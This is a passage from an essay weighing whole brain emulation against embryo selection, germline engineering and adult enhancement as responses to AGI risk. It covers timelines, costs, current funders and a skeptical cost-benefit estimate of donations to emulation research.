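Emulation also has the advantage of starting from a known adult. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, sanity and creativity to be harder to increase than intelligence, so he wants enough enhanced people that some will have all of these by luck. An emulation project could look for someone who already has them and who, unlike an embryo, could consent.

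But these advantages mostly require personal emulations, and the first human emulation will probably be generic. If it had to learn everything from childhood, 20 years of growing up would take four years at five times human speed. Running costs also limit the number of copies. Running 20 emulations would cost $7 billion a year. At Benson-Tilsen's price, the same amount could pay for engineered genomes for 70,000 children, but not for raising them.

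In the table, the emulation costs and dates come from the earlier estimates, and the entries for untested methods are rough.

| | Embryo selection | Germline engineering | Adult methods | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | 2042–2052 | Mid-2040s at the earliest | Early 2030s at best, possibly decades | Late 2040s on an optimistic schedule |
| Cost | About $40,000 per couple | $10–100 million to develop, then perhaps $100,000 per genome | Over $100 million for editing, over $1 billion for implants | Tens of billions to develop, then about $350 million per emulation per year |
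| Size of gain | About 4–7 IQ points | About 30–50 points in theory | Up to 30–45 points from editing, unknown for implants | Copies and up to five times the speed, no added intelligence at first |
| People affected | Children of couples who use IVF | Potentially many thousands | Fewer, if it needs brain surgery | About 20 copies on 1% of the world's AI chips |
| Reversible? | No | No, and descendants inherit the changes | Edits no, implants partly | Operators can stop or restore a copy, but the scan kills the original |
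| Legality | On sale in the United States | Banned in many countries | Needs approval as a medical treatment | No settled rules, and scanning a dying person raises homicide law |
| Public acceptance | Growing | Most contentious of the biological methods | Some acceptance as medicine | Largely untested |
| Risk of speeding up AI | Low | Moderate, but decades away | Moderate, and sooner | High, even from partial success |

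Public attitudes to embryo selection seem to be softening. Older surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found that 13% to 28% of people approved of selecting for intelligence. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Avoiding low IQ is a milder aim than creating geniuses, so this result is weak evidence about support for germline engineering.

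Professional bodies are more cautious than the public. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, although companies sell it.

### If AGI comes early, late or much later

If AGI arrives before 2035, neither brain emulation nor enhancing children will help. No enhanced child will be old enough, and no published schedule for achieving human emulation by then looks credible. A treatment that enhances adults is the only option that could in principle arrive in time, but nobody has one that works.

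If AGI arrives between 2035 and 2050, methods of enhancing adults have their best opportunity, because they could matter before any child born today finished a doctorate. Germline engineering might contribute a few very young researchers near the end of the period, and emulation might contribute a first generic model. Enhancement has a small advantage in this scenario, since the first enhanced people could join existing research teams, whereas a first emulation would need years of testing.

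If AGI arrives after 2050, or a pause delays it for several decades, germline engineering looks like the better first step. It costs far less to develop, its obstacles are mainly in stem-cell biology, and thousands of enhanced adults could be working by the 2060s. Emulation becomes more competitive as the delay grows, because emulations can be copied without biological limits once the technology works and computing gets cheaper. The two plans could be combined if both technologies arrived. The workshop group noted that smarter people could speed up emulation. They would also be better able to judge whether it was safe.

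The two plans need mostly different specialists. Germline engineering needs geneticists, stem-cell biologists and fertility doctors, while emulation needs microscopists and computational neuroscientists. The plans overlap most in brain implants, since better electrodes would help with both enhancement and the recordings needed for emulation.

Emulation and biological enhancement compete more directly for money, because both depend on a small group of donors who worry about AI and will fund unusual projects. Germline engineering can also draw on money unrelated to AI. Parents who want healthy children already pay for screening, whereas emulation has no comparable customers. The same laboratory methods would serve both health and intelligence. Sam Altman has backed Preventive, a company that researches embryo editing.

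## What extra funding would buy

Emulation has no paying customers yet, so its progress depends on what governments, companies and donors choose to spend. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably still below 5,000 when people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, mostly through small academic grants. That may be too low. The LessWrong user djbinder repeats the figure in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* but notes that it has no citation and gives an estimate of $2–4 billion from the AI model Claude. Total spending on neuroscience is around $30 billion a year, mostly for research on diseases, so the estimate depends on which studies count as basic.

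Emulation itself gets perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. AI research and development gets $100–200 billion a year, by djbinder's estimate. At that rate, AI developers spend $30 million in one to three hours.

### Who is paying and building in 2026

Only a few organizations work mainly on emulation or the tools for it. E11 Bio, the nonprofit that developed the PRISM barcodes, is building tools to map mouse brains. Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, is aiming for emulation itself. Nectome works on preserving brains well enough to scan them. Google contributes tracing software and helps map fly and fish brains, though emulation is a tiny part of its business.

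Public money pays for much brain mapping. One grant from the US BRAIN CONNECTS program provided $3.3 million in fiscal 2024 toward imaging 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole (NIH RePORTER, *BRAIN CONNECTS*). This support can end suddenly. The Trump administration canceled two of the program's grants, together worth more than $4 million, when it cut Harvard's federal funding (The Transmitter, *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*). Even if a team later gets the money back, it may already have lost people who took years to train.

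In September 2026 the University of Vermont announced a neurobiology observatory, which the National Science Foundation will fund with $19 million over five years. It is led by the neuroscientist Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The observatory will serve all of the life sciences. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* gives example questions such as how a shark's eye works and how a parasite gets into the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock would rather run many smaller projects for researchers who lack the equipment than look for another "Mount Everest" connectome. Emulation should benefit from the better methods, but much of the $19 million will go to other questions.

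Stanford's Digital Brain Project is further from emulation than it sounds. Its donors include Mark and Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026). The researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, described in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner records where their brains are active, and magnetic sensors outside the head record how the activity changes over time.

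The twin is meant to predict how a brain responds, partly to help doctors detect and treat brain disorders (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026). These scanners cannot resolve individual neurons or synapses, so the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain how brains work (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). Spending on "digital brains" could therefore grow a lot without bringing emulation much closer.

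Emulation also needs a kind of organization that universities rarely provide. Academic laboratories depend on short grants and on students who leave when they graduate, while startups need something to sell. A focused research organization, such as E11 Bio, is a nonprofit that hires a full-time team for a limited period to build one tool or dataset for other researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues think such organizations and specialized startups may suit emulation better than academic laboratories if they have reliable long-term funding. They suggest that $10 million or more could launch one to study how a neuron's structure determines its function.

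### What money can speed up

Extra funding would speed up scanning more than any other step. Scanning a human brain in one year with fast light microscopes would cost an estimated $4 billion. Taking four years would require a quarter as many microscopes and cost about $1 billion.

Money can also pay for faster imaging methods. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago part of cross-Chicago university collaboration to map the brain*, a scientist says the field is "kind of stuck at some hard limits" on imaging speed. His group won a $4.8 million grant to adapt a different type of electron microscope. If a grant of that size doubled the speed of a $4 billion scan, it would save about $2 billion.

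Experiments on how neurons learn can run in parallel too. According to djbinder's memo, making a million measurements in a year requires about 60 microscopes and five automated systems for growing cells, and making ten million requires ten times as many of each.

Some useful purchases are much cheaper. Researchers have no agreed way to judge a brain model, which is partly why they argued about whether Eon had uploaded a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues list shared tests for brain models among the projects that about $100,000 could fund. Such tests would help donors tell whether a project with an impressive video has made real progress.

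Researchers are harder to add quickly. If each one costs $250,000 a year including overhead, a gift of $1 billion over five years would pay for 800 researchers, more than the number now working directly on emulation. Most of them would have to come from neighboring fields or spend years in training.

### A schedule with a critical path

Suppose a project wants to emulate a mouse. It takes two years to hire people and equip laboratories. One team then spends five years scanning and tracing a mouse brain, while another spends four years working out how mouse neurons change with experience. Building and correcting the model takes two years. The researchers then spend a year comparing how the model and living mice learn. The total is

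2 + max(5, 4) + 2 + 1 = 10 years.

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. At first it runs through the scan. The durations are illustrative, but they show what happens when a sponsor adds money:

| Stage | Original budget | Four times as many microscopes | More money for every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire staff and equip laboratories | 2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
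| Scan and trace a mouse brain | 5 years | 1.25 years | 1.25 years |
| Learn how neurons change, at the same time as the scan | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Build and correct the model | 2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Compare its learning with that of living mice | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |

Quadrupling the number of microscopes shortens the scan by almost four years, but the project finishes only one year sooner because it then has to wait for the experiments on neurons. Adding even more microscopes would save no further time. Larger experiments can help by letting researchers answer more questions in each round, but every round still has to wait for cells to mature.

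The two teams may have to work one after the other, though, because the experiments might show that the scan needs another molecular label. djbinder warns that a mouse map made too early could lack the right information. If the scan has to wait for the experiments, the original schedule takes 14 years, and quadrupling the microscopes saves almost four years instead of one. A careful sponsor would pay for the experiments first and order most of the microscopes once the results showed what to scan for.

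### A skeptical estimate of the benefit

What would a donation do for AI safety? djbinder's memo gives a rough estimate, produced with extensive help from Claude. The estimate assumes that emulation arrives after AGI and matters only if a global pause stops further AI development while researchers build it. It has four parts:

1. *Time saved.* Spending $100 million before AGI would make emulation arrive about 0.3 months sooner after AGI. For example, if AGI is ten years away, the whole field's work until then might save two months, and the donation would make up about 15% of the field's spending. That gives 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 months.
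2. *A better chance of finishing before the pause collapses.* Those 0.3 months raise the chance by about 0.3 percentage points.
3. *The chance that this matters.* There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that governments would manage a pause. Together these make 1%.
4. *The stakes.* If emulations are useful and arrive in time, they reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

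The second part comes from a short calculation. Suppose the pause has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing and the emulation takes T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months. The probability of that is

e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT).

This is largest when h = 1/T, which gives Δ/(eT). It is smaller for a much sturdier pause, because there is little need to hurry, and for a much more fragile one, because the pause collapses anyway. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is about 0.9%. djbinder lowers the estimate to 0.3% because a real pause is unlikely to have exactly the right fragility.

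Multiplying the parts gives

0.003 × 0.01 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

for $100 million, or 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. In the usual unit for such estimates, a hundredth of a percentage point, that is 0.3 per billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rate does not apply to an actual gift of $1 billion. djbinder expects such a gift to save only 0.5 months, which would reduce the risk by 0.0005 percentage points. A gift of $10 million would save 0.15 months, five times as much per dollar as $100 million, and djbinder thinks it might be worthwhile.

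The inputs are guesses, and changing just one of them can move the answer tenfold:

| Input changed | Original value | New value | Result per $1 billion, in hundredths of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.3 |
| Time that $100 million saves | 0.3 months | 3 months | 3 |
| Yearly risk that the pause collapses | about 14%, implied by the 0.3% | 4% | 0.1 |
| Chance that emulations are useful | 10% | 50% | 1.5 |
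| Chance of a pause if they are useful | 10% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Reduction in risk if they arrive in time | 10 points | 1 point | 0.03 |

### Where the estimate may be wrong

The time saved could be much longer than 0.3 months. djbinder assumes that AI will redo most early work better and faster after AGI. That is plausible for software and theories, but even a very capable AI has to wait for neurons to grow. If a donor had already paid about $100 million for the right million measurements, researchers might be able to skip a batch after AGI and save one to three months.

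djbinder doubts that anyone could choose the right measurements without AI close to AGI. The doubt is reasonable, since nobody has yet tried to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron. But a pilot study would be cheap. By the memo's own figures, 10,000 measurements would take one microscope and one system for growing cells, and would cost about $5 million. Researchers have fitted detailed models of single chemical pathways in neurons with that many measurements or fewer.

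The estimate also gives no credit for emulations that arrive before AGI. In the earlier calculation that put 75% of the probability on AGI before 2035, bringing emulation forward by ten years added about four percentage points to its chance of arriving first. Suppose $1 billion brings it forward by one year and adds a tenth of that, or 0.4 points. With djbinder's 10% chance that emulations are useful and 10-point reduction in risk, the benefit is

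0.004 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.004 percentage points.

That is eight times djbinder's figure for $1 billion. With weights based on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's longer timelines, the benefit is about 0.013 points, or 26 times that figure. All of this value comes from futures in which AGI arrives after 2035, so a donor who is confident that AGI will come sooner should ignore it.

A pause could also begin before AI can build an emulation within a year. If the work took 25 years and the pause had a 4% risk of collapse each year, finishing a year sooner would raise the chance of success from 36.8% to 38.3%. With djbinder's other inputs unchanged, that is worth 0.0015 percentage points, or three times the memo's figure for $1 billion. Both comparisons assume that $1 billion would save a full year, which nobody has shown, although the sum is 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending.

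These changes make emulation look better, but the calculation leaves out the harm of bringing AGI forward by a day or so, which the donation would also do. The donation's benefit is tiny and exists in only 1% of possible futures, while the lost day matters in many more. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points, losing one day outweighs the donation's benefit. Many people who are worried enough about AI to want emulation would expect a year to help more than that.

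The one-day figure is an average over possible outcomes, and djbinder thinks the most likely effect is zero. The danger also depends on the project. Even Byrnes favors some brain mapping, but experiments on how neurons learn are harder to decide on, because emulation needs them most and AI developers might find them useful too. A donor could pay for the $5 million pilot, then use its findings to decide how much of the larger program to fund and whether to publish the results.

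### The case for paying anyway

Early funding can achieve a lot because the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that any person or funder who enters it can have an outsized impact, and djbinder's higher return for a $10 million gift supports this. 80,000 Hours considers research on whether to speed up emulation potentially very valuable and knows of nobody working on it full time, so funding one researcher could make a difference.

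Another argument for funding emulation is that it would insure against a long delay in AGI. Carboncopies discusses the possibility that AGI will either arrive during the current rapid growth in computing or take much longer. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending, so if computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion do not produce AGI, progress could slow and emulation would have more time. AI's recent progress makes such a slowdown less likely, but cheap insurance can be worth buying against an unlikely event. A few million dollars a year for training and shared data would keep the field ready to grow, while thousands of microscopes bought now could be obsolete before anyone knew what to scan for.

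Brain models could also have medical uses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, clinicians see them as a way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders more quickly and cheaply than in living patients. For a donor who values these benefits, the money could do some good even if AGI arrives before emulation.

Other funders may pay for some of this work anyway because it is medically useful, so a donor concerned with AI safety would add more by funding what they neglect. One example is recording brain activity in individual flies or fish and scanning the same animals' brains. This has little immediate medical value, but it should be done before anyone spends a billion dollars on a mouse brain.
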